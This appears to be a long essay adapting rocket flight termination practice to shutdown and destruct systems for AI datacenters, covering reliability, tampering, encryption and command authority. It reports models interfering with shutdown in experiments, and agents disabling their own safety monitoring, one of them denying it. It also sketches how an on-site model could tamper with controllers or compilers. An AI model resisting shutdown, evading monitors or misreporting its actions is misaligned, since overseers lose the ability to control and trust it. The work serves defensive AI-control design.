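Suppose a tenth of each channel's failures come from causes that disable every channel. Shared failures then have a probability of 0.001 and independent failures 0.009. With two channels, either of which can trigger a stop, the chance of a missed stop is about 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.0011, which is eleven times the earlier figure. Adding a third channel that can also act alone reduces it only to 0.0010, because the shared causes disable that channel too.

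Shared causes also produce false triggers. Requiring two channels to agree gives little protection if both read the same faulty sensor. If a tenth of each channel's failures are shared, the chance of a false trigger again rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011.

The two trip breakers at the Salem reactor in 1983 had this weakness, since both stuck when the protection system signaled them to open. A datacenter had a similar problem on 29 August 2025. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* (2025) describes how a blown inverter in one uninterruptible power supply (UPS) took 1.2 MW of power offline. The same failure shut down all the chillers and water pumps, so having several chillers did not keep the datacenter from overheating, and staff had to start turning off computers.

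Rocket regulators have long known that a single cause can make a component and its backup fail together. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight safety system analysis* (2011), part of the FAA's old rules, required designers to account for any such cause. The FAA's draft guide also covers hardware that the termination system shares with the rest of the rocket. Designers must show that no common cause could make the mission and the termination system fail at the same time, because the public would need the system when the mission fails.

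Duplicate hardware can't catch a mistake in the instructions that both copies follow. For an autonomous flight termination system (AFTS), the Range Commanders Council therefore has one organisation write and validate the termination rules that engineers load before launch, and a second organisation validate them separately. A datacenter with two shutdown controllers could buy them from different manufacturers and update them on different days.

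### Ten minutes or five years

A rocket's termination system might be armed for ten minutes and a datacenter's for five years. The datacenter's system would have about 263,000 times as long to go off by mistake.

Suppose a system barely met the FAA's old limit of one unwanted command in ten million flights, and each flight lasted ten minutes. If it ran in a datacenter for five years at the same error rate, the chance of a false trigger would be about 2.6%. Across 100 such sites, two or three would probably stop by mistake. That would be tolerable if the stop were reversible. But if each site had $10 billion of hardware and a false trigger destroyed all of it, the average loss would be about $260 million per site.

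The Range Commanders Council requires the launch company to formally accept the risk to its mission from false triggers caused by a single fault, in writing for some software faults. This makes the company consider that risk before launch. A datacenter owner could sign a similar statement, but it would have to cover years of operation, and the owner's lenders and insurers would probably want to see the risk calculation.

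Time also makes missed stops more likely. A reliability of 0.999 for a ten-minute flight is a prediction covering about 15 minutes. A system that barely met that figure and had a constant failure rate would run for about ten days on average before failing. Real equipment should last much longer in a datacenter, where it doesn't have to endure a launch, but a rocket's reliability figure doesn't apply directly there.

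Regular tests limit the problem by finding hidden faults. Suppose a channel has a 2% chance each year of developing a fault that nobody notices until the next test. If technicians test it once a year, a fault lasts six months on average, so the channel is out of order about 1% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to less than 0.1%, while going five years without a test raises the average to about 5%. Rocket crews test much closer to use. The Range Commanders Council normally wants the full test of an AFTS within three days of flight, and the FAA's draft allows 14 days for its less demanding standard.

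### Accidents with emergency power-off buttons

Datacenters already have false triggers, because people sometimes press the emergency power-off button by mistake. *Don't Push That Button*, by the backup company Backblaze, describes one case at a datacenter the company used. At 7:35 one evening, a security guard let a door slam, which opened the button's protective cover and set off an alarm. The guard pressed the button to silence the alarm and cut all power to that zone. Staff had fully restored power within 28 minutes.

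A more disruptive case occurred on 29 August 2021, when the control centre for New York's subway lost power and trains stopped on many lines for several hours. Investigators concluded that someone had most likely pressed the emergency power-off button, according to findings reproduced in *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)* (2021), a post from NANOG, a group of North American network engineers. The button had no protective cover. In a reply to the post, Huff recalled an incident about 25 years earlier at an insurance company's datacenter, where an operator stood between visiting schoolchildren and the mainframe to protect it, then leaned back onto the button.

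An engineer quoted by NANOG (2007) described an electrician who pressed a lit emergency power-off switch on the way out of a server room. The electrician thought the light meant that the room was already running on emergency power.

Covers prevent some of these accidents but can also cause confusion. According to NANOG's *Famous operational issues* (2021), one site installed a cover after a series of accidental shutdowns. Its engineers then learned that some covers hold the button down after someone presses it, so that nobody can restore power too early.

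The usual layout also makes false triggers more likely. The server room described in UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* has a covered button at each exit, and any one of them cuts all the power. That is right for a system meant to save someone from electrocution, but it would be a terrible way to control a destruct system.

The outage can last much longer than the loss of power, because staff have to restart the machines in the right order. After a power failure in November 2023, the internet company Cloudflare needed about 72 hours to restart a large datacenter. By the next failure, it had cut the restart time to about 10 hours, according to Cloudflare's *Major data center power failure (again)*.

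Companies seldom publish the cost of an accidental shutdown, but British Airways' parent company put the cost of one in May 2017 at about £58 million. An engineer had disconnected the power at one of the airline's datacenters, and the uncontrolled return of power damaged equipment. The outage disrupted the journeys of about 75,000 passengers. Most outages cost far less. In a 2025 survey covering outages of every kind, cited in BRG's *When Cyber Meets Concrete*, more than half of respondents said their latest significant outage had cost over $100,000, and 20% said over $1 million.

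The cost of idle hardware gives a rough minimum for the cost of a false trigger at an AI datacenter. If $10 billion of equipment lasts five years, each day of its life costs about $5.5 million. A 28-minute stop would waste about $100,000, a 10-hour restart about $2.3 million and a 72-hour restart about $16 million.

These stories are good evidence that trained people press the wrong button even when it is clearly marked. But they are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens, because engineers write about the mistakes and not about the years without any.

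### Most alarms would be false

So far the false triggers have come from faulty equipment or carelessness. A termination system that works perfectly can still stop the wrong datacenter if the people in charge believe a false alarm. How often this happens depends heavily on how rare real emergencies are.

Suppose 1,000 sites together have an average of one real emergency a year. The monitoring system detects 90% of emergencies and raises one false alarm per site every ten years. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has enough experience to measure them. Each year, the 1,000 sites would average 0.9 real alarms and 100 false ones, so about 0.9% of alarms would be real.

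Rockets are different because they fail often. Wilde puts the failure rate at around 1% for even the most reliable expendable rockets and near 30% for the first launches of new ones from experienced manufacturers. If monitoring caught 90% of failures and raised a false alarm on one good flight in 1,000, about 90% of alarms on the most reliable rockets would be real. Some failed rockets break up on their own, but a safety officer who sees an alarm still has much better reason to believe it than a datacenter's staff would.

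Now suppose officials can destroy $10 billion of hardware in response to one alarm. They lose the hardware whether the alarm is real or false, but destroying it helps only if the alarm is real. On average, destruction pays only if

share of alarms that are real × extra harm avoided > cost of the hardware

To be justified when 0.9% of alarms are real, destruction must prevent just over $1.1 trillion more harm than a reversible stop would ($10 billion ÷ 0.0089). That equals about 85,000 deaths at the roughly $13 million per life that US transport regulators use.

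The result depends on the assumed frequency of emergencies. This table keeps the other assumptions the same and compares destruction with a one-day shutdown that costs $5.5 million in idle hardware.

| Real emergencies per 1,000 site-years | Share of alarms that are real | Extra harm that destruction must avoid | Harm that a one-day stop must avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09% | $11 trillion | $6 billion |
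| 1 | 0.9% | $1.1 trillion | $610 million |
| 10 | 8% | $120 billion | $66 million |
| 100 | 47% | $21 billion | $12 million |

Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might reply that $1.1 trillion is a small price for preventing one. That is a strong argument for stopping the machines, even on weak evidence, but it supports destroying them only if a reversible stop would fail to prevent the catastrophe.

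A reversible stop also gives investigators time to find out whether the alarm is real. Suppose they confirm 90% of real emergencies and 1% of false alarms. Of the 100.9 alarms, they would confirm 0.81 real ones and one false one, so about 45% of confirmed alarms would be real. The extra harm needed to justify destruction would fall from $1.1 trillion to about $22 billion. This works only if the investigators have evidence besides the monitoring data that caused the alarm, since that data could mislead them too.

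There may be no time to investigate during an armed seizure, but soldiers at the gate are much harder to mistake than odd activity on a network. If real seizures and false seizure alarms each occurred once per 1,000 site-years, about 47% of alarms would be real. Destroying the chips would then be worthwhile if the attackers could otherwise use them to do more than $21 billion of harm, even with the breakers locked, the keys erased and the licences expired.

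## Keeping the system independent and hard to tamper with

Reliability figures for rocket termination systems cover only accidental failures. A system that fails by chance once in 1,000 uses could fail every time against someone who knows which fault to cause, and vibration tests would not reveal this weakness. Rocket designers can mostly ignore this problem because nothing on board a rocket resists termination. The US range rules deal mainly with heat, shock, radio noise and human error, though they include some protection against false commands. In an AI datacenter, the termination system might also have to work despite interference from the operator's own employees, thieves, a foreign state, or the software running on the machines it is meant to stop.

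### Who might interfere

Different adversaries can reach different parts of a site. The entries below are inferences from how datacenters work.

| Adversary | What it can probably reach | Likely result | Most useful protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model on the site | The machines it runs on, their networks and passwords, and any software it helps to maintain | Missed stop | No connection to the termination system |
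| Hackers elsewhere | Remote command lines, office networks, suppliers' updates | Either error | Signed commands, few connections |
| A dishonest employee | The rooms, keys and passwords that come with the job | Either error | Two people for every sensitive task |
| An operator refusing an order | The whole building | Missed stop | Outside control of breakers or licences |
| Thieves | The chips they carry away | Missed stop | Expiring usage licences |
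| A foreign state | All of the above, the factories that make the parts and, after a seizure, the site itself | Either error | Keys stored elsewhere, several suppliers |

In shutdown experiments in 2025 and 2026, researchers found some models interfering with attempts to turn them off. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine work and that one had falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet and thinks its agents may have been too persistent. The cause matters a lot for training the next model but very little for designing a termination system, because an agent that disables a controller by mistake leaves the site just as unprotected as one that does it on purpose.

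The operator may be the hardest adversary to design against, because it owns the building, pays the staff and has plenty of time. Seals and cameras would deter a company that fears prosecution, but not an army, which doesn't care whether anyone finds out. Adversaries can also work together. For example, a foreign state might recruit an employee, or a model might persuade one to help it.

### What independence would require

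An FTS must work independently of the rest of the rocket. This rule covers much of what a datacenter would need, but it is designed for broken equipment rather than intruders.

| Part | What the range rules already require | What a datacenter would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A source for each string, independent of the rest of the rocket | Batteries that the building's controls cannot switch off |
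| Wiring | Separate cables and connectors for each string | Alarms that report an opened conduit or cut cable |
| Sensors | At least two independent tracking sources for an autonomous system | Meters that bypass the operator's monitoring software |
| Controllers | No failure elsewhere on the rocket may disable the FTS | No network or password in common with the computing equipment |
| Staff | Range staff control the consoles and their keys | Maintenance workers who do not report to the operator |
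| Software | No hidden features, and an independent check | No code that the site's AI helps to write or maintain |

Electricity meters are good sensors because accelerators can't compute without drawing power. A meter on each feed, wired straight to the termination controller, would show whether the machines had stopped even if a model had falsified the operator's logs. It would not show what the machines had been computing.

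The termination system also has to report its own condition, which normally means connecting it to a network. To avoid giving intruders a way in, engineers can send the reports over a one-way link, an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the system's end and only a receiver at the other, so no command can come back along it. Stop commands would arrive on a separate line that carries nothing else.

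A 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shows why this separation matters. The attackers installed malicious software on the plant's emergency shutdown controllers. The controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant, which led engineers to discover the intrusion. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block new programs, but the staff had left it in the position that allowed them, probably for convenience.

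After the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, less internet access and tighter control of model weights. Those measures make it harder for agents to get out. A termination system also needs a barrier that prevents an agent with full control of the computing equipment from reaching the breakers.

According to the Range Commanders Council, range safety staff must control every step of powering and activating the flight termination system (FTS) unless the range waives this requirement. The launch company may have to pay for a special control panel, but it cannot take any action that activates the FTS without the range's approval. Datacenter operators could likewise pay for termination equipment that someone else controls. The people who repair that equipment would also need to be independent of the operator, because a technician with access to the inside of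 the cabinet can do as much harm as someone with the authority to order termination.

Complete separation isn't always necessary. Some remotely piloted aircraft have one independent termination path and use the ordinary control link as the second. The Council allows this if the independent path has priority and the ordinary link can neither override it nor cause it to fail. A datacenter could similarly use its job scheduler as the second path, with the breakers as the independent one. In most emergencies the scheduler would be the quickest and gentlest way to stop a model, and the breakers would still work if someone had tampered with the scheduler.

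### Software that no AI has touched

The Council bans undocumented features and "backdoor" capabilities from FTS software. Independent reviewers must check the software before formal production begins and check every later change in the same way. This review can take much longer than building the equipment. Engineers at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center completed 95% of the design and hardware for a new command system between January and May 2008, but safety acceptance took until February 2010 (Tow, 2011, *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*). An independent team reviewed all the critical code and took part in the tests.

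Banning code that the AI helps to write has no precedent in rocket range safety, because a rocket cannot write its own termination software. The ban would have to cover the engineers' tools as well. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can insert a feature that appears nowhere in the source code. If a model had altered the compiler, a termination controller could be compromised even if people had written every line of its code. The best defence is probably to use very little software. Relays, which are simple electrical switches, can open a breaker without software.

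Models are good at finding security flaws, so keeping AI away from the code altogether would mean losing that help. One compromise would be to give a copy to another developer's model and have people check and make any changes. That model would then know a great deal about the system, so the designers should assume that an adversary knows everything except the secret keys, as is already standard in cryptography.

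### Protecting the command link

The US Air Force lost a $45 million Global Hawk drone on 29 March 1999 because of a test meant for a different aircraft. The drone was flying over California when it picked up a termination signal from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, FlightGlobal reported. The Air Force coordinated radio frequencies only within each training area, but an aircraft at high altitude can receive signals from much farther away. The drone shut down its engine, erased its classified data and dived into the desert. It could not distinguish the Nellis signal from its own team's, according to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*.

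In November 2001 a range destroyed an Army missile from Kodiak, Alaska, while it was flying normally. Control of its flight termination system was passing from a ground transmitter to one on an aircraft, according to NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001). Nobody had attacked either vehicle, but a receiver that accepts another team's test signal would presumably accept an attacker's too. *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS) Flight Demonstration and Results* (Tow and Arce, 2008) lists both accidents among the events that led to a new, encrypted system.

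The standard receiver at the time responded to a simple sequence of three tones and used much the same technology as FM radio. *The Design and Development of the Prototype Enhanced Flight Termination System* states that such receivers do not offer a high level of security. Large launchers and the Space Shuttle used a stronger version, whose command was a pattern of eleven characters made of tones. Tow and Arce call it "secure but not encrypted". An outsider would have had trouble guessing the pattern, but the transmission did not hide it.

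The new system sends digital messages encrypted with a secret key. Each message identifies the range, the transmitter and the vehicle, so a command for one drone should have no effect on another. It also contains a counter tied to the transmitter, which prevents anyone from replaying an old command. Extra data lets the receiver correct errors caused by radio interference.

The system terminated an air-to-air missile in a live test over Florida in October 2007. By March 2011 the ranges had used it in about 40 flights and 40 ground tests without a failure, according to Tow. Nobody is known to have attacked it during those operations, so the record is better evidence of its reliability than of its security.

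Encryption protects the system only if the keys are kept secure. The US National Security Agency generates the keys for this system, and staff load them with a special device. The receivers normally stay in locked cabinets or controlled rooms, and classified keys require a classified safe. NASA headquarters has to approve plans for even a basic functional test of a receiver. Engineers can use published keys for factory tests, so the manufacturer never needs the real ones. These precautions take time and money, and not every range user has to take them. The Range Commanders Council's 2025 standard dropped the eleven-character receivers but still allows ordinary tone receivers alongside encrypted ones.

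A datacenter would need a somewhat different design because its receiver would spend years in a building that an adversary might own. The rocket system uses the same secret key at both ends, so anyone who extracts it from a receiver can send valid commands. That risk is modest for a rocket's receiver, which is kept in a locked cabinet before flight and then falls into the sea. Digital signatures would be safer for a datacenter because, as in Petrie's chip design, the equipment on site would hold only a public key and no secret that could be used to forge commands.

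The equipment would also have to stay in service after its encryption method became outdated. The ranges chose a method called Triple DES in 2002, and US government standards ruled it out for encrypting new data after 2023. Honeywell's termination receiver, the *EFTR80-1*, uses it. The practical danger is small, because the method's best-known weakness matters only when one key encrypts a very large amount of data, and termination commands are short. Still, a datacenter controller should be built so that its encryption method can be changed as well as its keys. That update process would need at least as much protection as the stop command, since anyone who controlled it could install their own keys.

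An autonomous flight termination system has no command link, so an attacker would target its file of flight limits. Engineers calculate these limits during mission planning and digitally sign them when loading them, according to *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025). Changing them in flight is possible but requires more checks and the range's explicit approval. If a datacenter's controller opened the breakers automatically above some limit, an attacker could prevent a needed shutdown by raising the limit or trigger a false one by lowering it.

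### Boxes that erase their keys

Banks, certificate authorities and governments keep their most important keys in cryptographic modules, devices that use a key internally without revealing it. The US standard for these modules, FIPS 140-3, has four levels of security and covers areas including physical protection, software, logins and self-tests, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

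At level 1, a module needs only ordinary production-quality parts. Level 2 adds an opaque cover and seals or coatings that show signs of tampering. According to a table by the testing laboratory atsec (2019), a level 3 module must detect someone opening its covers or doors and respond by erasing any unprotected keys. Level 4 requires a protective envelope that detects attempts to get in from any direction. The login rules also become stricter. At level 2 the module can identify users by role, at level 3 it must identify each person, and at level 4 it must require more than one kind of proof, such as a password and a physical token.

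These modules would suit the termination authority's own offices well. If burglars stole one that held the signing key, they would find the key erased, and the authority could restore it from a backup.

At the datacenter, a controller that erases its keys when it detects tampering could miss a stop command. If it needs a key to recognise the command, an attacker could open the box, trigger the erasure and leave the site with no way to receive it. Designers could avoid this by making the controller open the breakers whenever it erases its keys. Usage licences mostly avoid the problem, because a device that can no longer verify licences cannot renew them, and the chips stop.

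Anyone who can reach the termination controller with a screwdriver could then shut down the site. That seems acceptable for a reversible stop, because that person could probably reach a breaker or an emergency power-off button anyway, and the alarm would show the authority where to look.

Even a heavily armoured FIPS 140-3 module will sign any command from a properly authorised user, including one who is lying, mistaken or acting under threat. The certification covers only the module, not the breaker that carries out the command.

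### Always and never

A nuclear weapon has to work when the proper authority orders its use and must not work at any other time. American weapon designers call this "always/never". The two requirements conflict, because each added lock is one more thing that could fail when someone needs the weapon.

In the early 1960s, US officials worried about nuclear weapons stationed with allied forces in Europe, because sometimes only a few American guards kept other people from using them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for these weapons. These are coded locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The troops guarding the weapon do not have the code, so capturing them along with the weapon is not enough to arm it.

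Other features protect against accidents. Strong barriers block stray electrical signals, and deliberately fragile parts fail early in a fire, leaving the weapon unable to detonate. Since 1968, the US has required the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to be below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash.

A damaged flight termination system (FTS) should still be able to end the flight, whereas a damaged nuclear weapon should become useless. For AI hardware, a reversible stop should follow the FTS rule and a destruct system should follow the nuclear one. Fire or tampering could safely open the breakers but should leave any destruct device unable to act. To guard against accidental activation, a destruct system would also need a standard closer to the nuclear one than to the FAA's old limit for unwanted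 commands.

Locks do little good if the people who operate them care only that the weapon always works when ordered. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the US Air Force had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at all zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force later denied ever using such a code. Whether or not Blair was right, the temptation to bypass the lock is easy to understand. Datacenter staff would instead be tempted to make a shutdown less likely, because their employer loses money from every false trigger and may never see a real emergency. They might leave a controller in test mode or put off repairing a faulty string. Unannounced inspections might protect against this better than stronger cryptography.

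### The termination system as a target

Terrorists or a rival company might want to trigger the termination system rather than disable it. They could shut down a datacenter that was operating safely, or threaten to do so unless the owner paid.

Attackers have already used this method on electricity grids. In December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three electricity distributors in Ukraine and opened breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within about six hours, largely by sending workers to the substations to close the breakers by hand. The equipment the attackers used worked as designed, and the damage was limited because people could reverse its effects.

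A shared key would let an attacker hit many datacenters at once. If 100 sites, each with $10 billion of hardware, accepted commands signed with the same key, a thief could waste about $550 million of computing time by stopping them all for a day. If the key controlled a destruct system, the loss could reach $1 trillion. Such a key would be valuable enough that a foreign state could spend years and a very large budget trying to steal it.

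Giving each site its own key would limit the damage from one theft, but not if the authority kept all the keys in the same vault. The authority could also cap the number of sites that one order can stop, and require a second approval and a short delay for orders above the cap. Because the cap would slow the response to a model that had spread to hundreds of sites, it should be high for reversible stops. No remote command should be able to destroy hardware at more than one site.

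The command that disarms the system needs at least as much protection as the one that triggers it, because a wrongly sent disarm command could keep the system from stopping the datacenter when needed, without anyone noticing. On rockets, a transmitter that can disarm the FTS in flight must be designed so that no single fault can send the disarm command by mistake. A datacenter could go further and have no remote disarm command. Technicians would then have to disarm the system on site, and the authority would see them do it.

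### Local, remote or shared command

Rocket ranges use both local and remote command. Dryden's system had a panel for the range safety officer and another local command panel. Kratos' *Flight Termination System* describes a transmitter that staff can command from its front panel or remotely over a network. It comes with a separate receiver that records the transmission, so staff can confirm which command went out. A datacenter authority would want a similar record, kept where the datacenter operator cannot edit it.

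Local command is fast and needs no outside communication link. But it works only if someone on site is willing to act, so it is nearly useless against an operator that refuses an order. The people with access are also easy to find and therefore easy to threaten.

Remote command works even when the operator is unwilling, but an attacker can try to reach it from anywhere or cut the line. It can also fail along with the network it is meant to control. Facebook's October 2021 outage took down many of the tools its engineers would normally have used to fix it. They had to go to the datacenters, where tight physical security slowed them down.

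With multi-party command, several people in different places each hold a key, and a set number of them must agree to give the order. Suppose there are five keyholders, each with a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes and a 1% chance of having lost control of their key. If any three can give the order, the chance of a timely order is about 99%, and an attacker has only about a one in 100,000 chance of having enough keys. If all five must agree, the chance of a timely order falls to 59%. A single keyholder would be less likely to respond in time than the three-of-five arrangement, and easier to compromise.

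Those figures assume that the keyholders' problems are unrelated. Five officials who work in the same building, use the same phones or answer to the same minister could all become unreachable or be overruled at once. Choosing independent keyholders matters more than adding a sixth, though who may lawfully hold the keys is a separate question.

Either the on-site staff or the remote authority should be able to trigger a reversible stop alone. Restarting should require both, so that neither an operator acting alone nor a thief with one stolen key can undo the stop.

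A destruct system, if anyone ever built one, would need people to agree before it could act. Attackers could capture an operator on site, or cut the line if the system relied on a remote command. The nuclear approach suggests dividing the job so that several distant officials release a code to arm the system, and someone at the site then decides whether to trigger it. If the officials released the code as soon as an attack seemed likely, cutting the line afterwards would not help the attackers. Until the code was released, nobody at the site could trigger the system, even under threat.

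## Deciding when to terminate

A termination authority with secure keys still has to know when to use them. Rocket ranges settle most of this before launch, so during flight the safety officer or the onboard computer mainly has to check whether the rocket has crossed a preset line.

### Lines drawn before launch

Engineers call the predicted landing point on the safety officer's map the instantaneous impact point. Computers can recalculate it throughout the flight from the rocket's position and velocity alone, even if nobody knows what has gone wrong.

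Analysts set limits in advance on where that point may go. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), a guide for launch companies, tells analysts to estimate a debris footprint, the area that would, with at least 97% confidence, contain all the hazardous wreckage from a break-up. They widen the footprint to allow for fragments that bounce or explode, and place the limits so that ending the flight at a limit keeps the danger to the public low.

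The placement of a destruct line has to allow for delay. Suppose the rocket's predicted landing point is moving at 5 km per second, the officer takes four seconds to react and the equipment takes another half second. The point will travel 22.5 km after it crosses the line, so the line has to be at least that far short of whatever it protects. If a computer makes the decision almost instantly, 2.5 km is enough. The FAA wants estimates of the officer's reaction time to come from studies of how officers respond to simulated failures, because it is usually the longest and least certain delay.

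The duty to act is also fixed in advance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Launch safety rules* (2008), the flight safety system had to "terminate flight" when valid data showed that the rocket had violated a limit. Part 450 has replaced that text but keeps the duty. An engineer can't delay termination because of a belief that the rocket is about to recover.

A launch company might still argue that a failing flight is worth continuing, so the FAA has it define a "useful mission" beforehand, meaning one that can achieve at least one objective. Once the rocket can no longer do that, the priority changes from completing the mission to ending it safely. The company chooses the objectives, but the FAA's *Flight Abort Hazard Control Strategy* (2024) excludes collecting data about the failure. Otherwise every failing rocket would have a useful mission, since engineers can always learn something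 from a failure. A similar rule would keep an AI company from citing data collection as a reason to leave a misbehaving model running.

Before a rocket flies over Africa or Europe on its way to orbit, it may have to pass a "gate", a limit it can cross only if its readings are normal. The readings might include tank pressure, acceleration, rate of rotation and whether the rocket can still reach a safe orbit. At an ordinary limit, the flight continues unless something is wrong, but at a gate it ends unless the rocket appears to be working normally. An AI developer could use a gate before giving a new model internet access, while the model is still easy to stop.

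The rules also have to prevent terminations that make things worse. The FAA requires limits set so that ending a flight does not put the public at more risk than letting it continue. If a rocket fails over a city, it may be safer to wait until it has passed the city before destroying it. Shutting down a datacenter that runs software for ambulance dispatchers could also endanger people, and its operator could reduce that risk by arranging in advance for another site to take over the service.

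### When the tracking data disappears

A rocket that disappears from the tracking screens may be flying normally, heading for a town or already in pieces. Nobody can tell which without tracking data, so the rules base the decision to terminate on elapsed time instead of the predicted landing point.

When all tracking is lost, a countdown starts. Analysts have calculated beforehand how soon the rocket could reach a limit from where it was last seen, and if the data has not returned by then, the flight is terminated. If the rocket was already outside the limits of a useful mission, termination is normally immediate. If it was flying normally, the countdown should be long enough to cover ordinary gaps in the data. If it can no longer reach any limit, the loss of data is not a reason to act.

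Datacenters could copy this approach, which is more flexible than a single timeout. A site serving a well-tested model might have 24 hours to restore a broken line to the termination authority. A site testing agents' hacking skills might have five minutes, and a site that had just violated another limit might have no time at all.

### From safety officer to onboard computer

An autonomous flight termination system moves this whole process onto the rocket. Its computer compares the rocket's position and velocity with the mission's limits, using readings from satellite navigation receivers and from sensors that measure acceleration and rotation.

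An autonomous system decides in milliseconds, while a human operator typically takes three to five seconds, Brian Hall of NASA told O'Callaghan in *Aerospace America*. It also keeps working when the rocket is over the horizon, where ground antennas can't reach it. If several boosters are returning to Earth while an upper stage flies on, each can carry its own unit.

According to Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, NASA's project manager expected the unit to take a year to develop, but it took four years and hundreds of tests. In February 2017, a Falcon 9 became the first rocket to fly from Cape Canaveral with an autonomous system in charge. Wayne Monteith, the general who approved it, told O'Callaghan that the launch was "very tense" despite all the data in its favour.

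The software has two parts that need different kinds of checking. The core program is the same from flight to flight, while the mission data load contains the limits for one flight. The Space Force's 2026 certification roadmap sets out the policies and standards a system has to meet. Vandenberg Space Force Base's online portal lists the roadmap, a timeline and test cases for validating the mission data load, and a comparison of the capabilities and deficiencies of each core software release. Launch companies have to agree with the base's safety office on which requirements apply to their rocket, so they cannot treat the portal as a checklist.

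The portal also lists requirements for a display that safety staff watch on launch day. People still monitor the flight, but the decision to end it depends on rules they approved earlier.

With the old system, preparing the range's equipment for a different rocket often took 72 hours, a retired Air Force colonel told O'Callaghan. The Space Force's goal for autonomous launches is one hour or less by October 2028, according to a planning document from AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office. The new system also needs fewer government staff at consoles and less of the ageing ground equipment. Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force* reports that the service credited it with making three Falcon 9 launches possible within 11 days.

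Launches from the two main US spaceports rose from about 10 a year in the mid-2010s to more than 100 in the mid-2020s (Schill, 2026, *Enabling Massive Gains in U.S. Launch Frequency*). Autonomous termination helped, probably by removing a bottleneck rather than causing the increase. Reusable rockets, simpler licensing and demand for thousands of internet satellites also contributed.

The change has also been slow. In 2019 the Air Force ordered launch companies to switch by 1 October 2025. Schill writes that United Launch Alliance got waivers for a few later launches, and that the Space Force will keep its ground-based system until October 2030 because some military test vehicles cannot switch. Keeping the old equipment reduces the savings from switching, although the Space Force has passed recurring costs on to its customers.

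### What the launch record shows

A termination can go wrong because the sensors give misleading data, the rule is flawed, a person misjudges the situation, or the equipment fails. Most of the well-known cases have one of these causes.

SpaceX's F9R Dev1, a three-engine test rocket for practising landings, destroyed itself over the company's site at McGregor, Texas, on 22 August 2014. SpaceX blamed a blocked sensor port. On an operational Falcon 9, other sensors would have outvoted the bad reading, but the test rocket had no such voting. The fault was in the rocket's controls, and the termination system worked correctly, ending the flight inside the test area without hurting anyone.

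The Ariane 5 launch of 25 January 2018 is harder to classify. According to ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018), both of the rocket's inertial units, which measure which way it is pointing, received the usual starting direction of 90° instead of the 70° this mission needed. Because both had the same error, comparing them would not have revealed it. The rocket left French Guiana on the wrong heading, and Arianespace (2018) says the deviation caused the loss of telemetry 9 minutes and 26 seconds into the flight.

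Nobody terminated the flight. O'Callaghan writes that the rocket passed over the town of Kourou. Other accounts say that it passed close by, and that officials decided debris from a termination might hit the town. Seradata's *Arianespace knows cause of Ariane 5 flight deviation* (2018) reports that the satellites reached orbit at an inclination of 20.6° to the equator instead of 3°, and its headline says that concern about range safety remained.

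The original fault was in the data that the rocket's sensors relied on. Whether the officials also made a mistake depends on how dangerous the actual path was. The FAA uses this launch as an example of a healthy rocket on the wrong heading, and says such a rocket should be allowed to continue if its new path would have met the public risk limits as a planned flight. This rule is sensible, but it works only if officials notice the error early enough to compare the risks. If they first notice when the rocket is beside a town, termination may already be the worse choice.

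An autonomous system destroyed the first KAIROS rocket about five seconds after it lifted off in Japan on 13 March 2024. Space One, the company that built the rocket, later found that it had been working normally. The engineers had overestimated how fast the solid fuel would burn, so they set the minimum allowed speed too high. The sensors measured the rocket's speed correctly, and the computer applied the limit as written.

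Automating termination removes the officer's mistakes on launch day, but people still write the limits. A mistake in those limits can end a good flight before anyone has time to object, as the KAIROS flight shows. O'Callaghan's claim that taking the human out of the process "eliminated the possibility of human error" is therefore too strong.

When Challenger broke up in 1986, the range safety officer had to use judgment because the rules did not fit the situation well. The usual plots were a poor guide to two boosters flying loose. According to the Presidential Commission, the officer saw on video that one booster had steadied and might endanger land or ships, and so recommended destroying both. A computer with limits written only for an intact Shuttle might not have handled this case correctly.

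Judgment can also fail. On 15 February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B veered off course just after liftoff from Xichang and crashed near a village. The government reported six deaths, while O'Callaghan cites independent reports of hundreds. According to Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, the rocket had a termination system, but officials chose not to use it because they feared hitting valuable buildings near the pad. Eleazer was an outside observer, so this explanation is uncertain. If he is right, the crash shows why officials should weigh these risks before launch, when nobody is trying to save a particular building.

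On Starship's first full test flight, on 20 April 2023, the autonomous termination system correctly issued a destruct command after the rocket left its planned path. The FAA (2023) says that the rocket broke up only after an "unexpected delay", which O'Callaghan puts at about 40 seconds. According to SpaceX, every detonator fired, but Elon Musk, its chief executive, said the charges took far too long to rupture the tanks. The rocket kept tumbling until it reached thicker air. It was over the Gulf of Mexico, and nobody was hurt. The FAA accepted a list of 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system.

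A datacenter could have the same failure if a controller reported sending the stop command but the machines kept running, so electricity meter readings would be needed to confirm that the machines had stopped.

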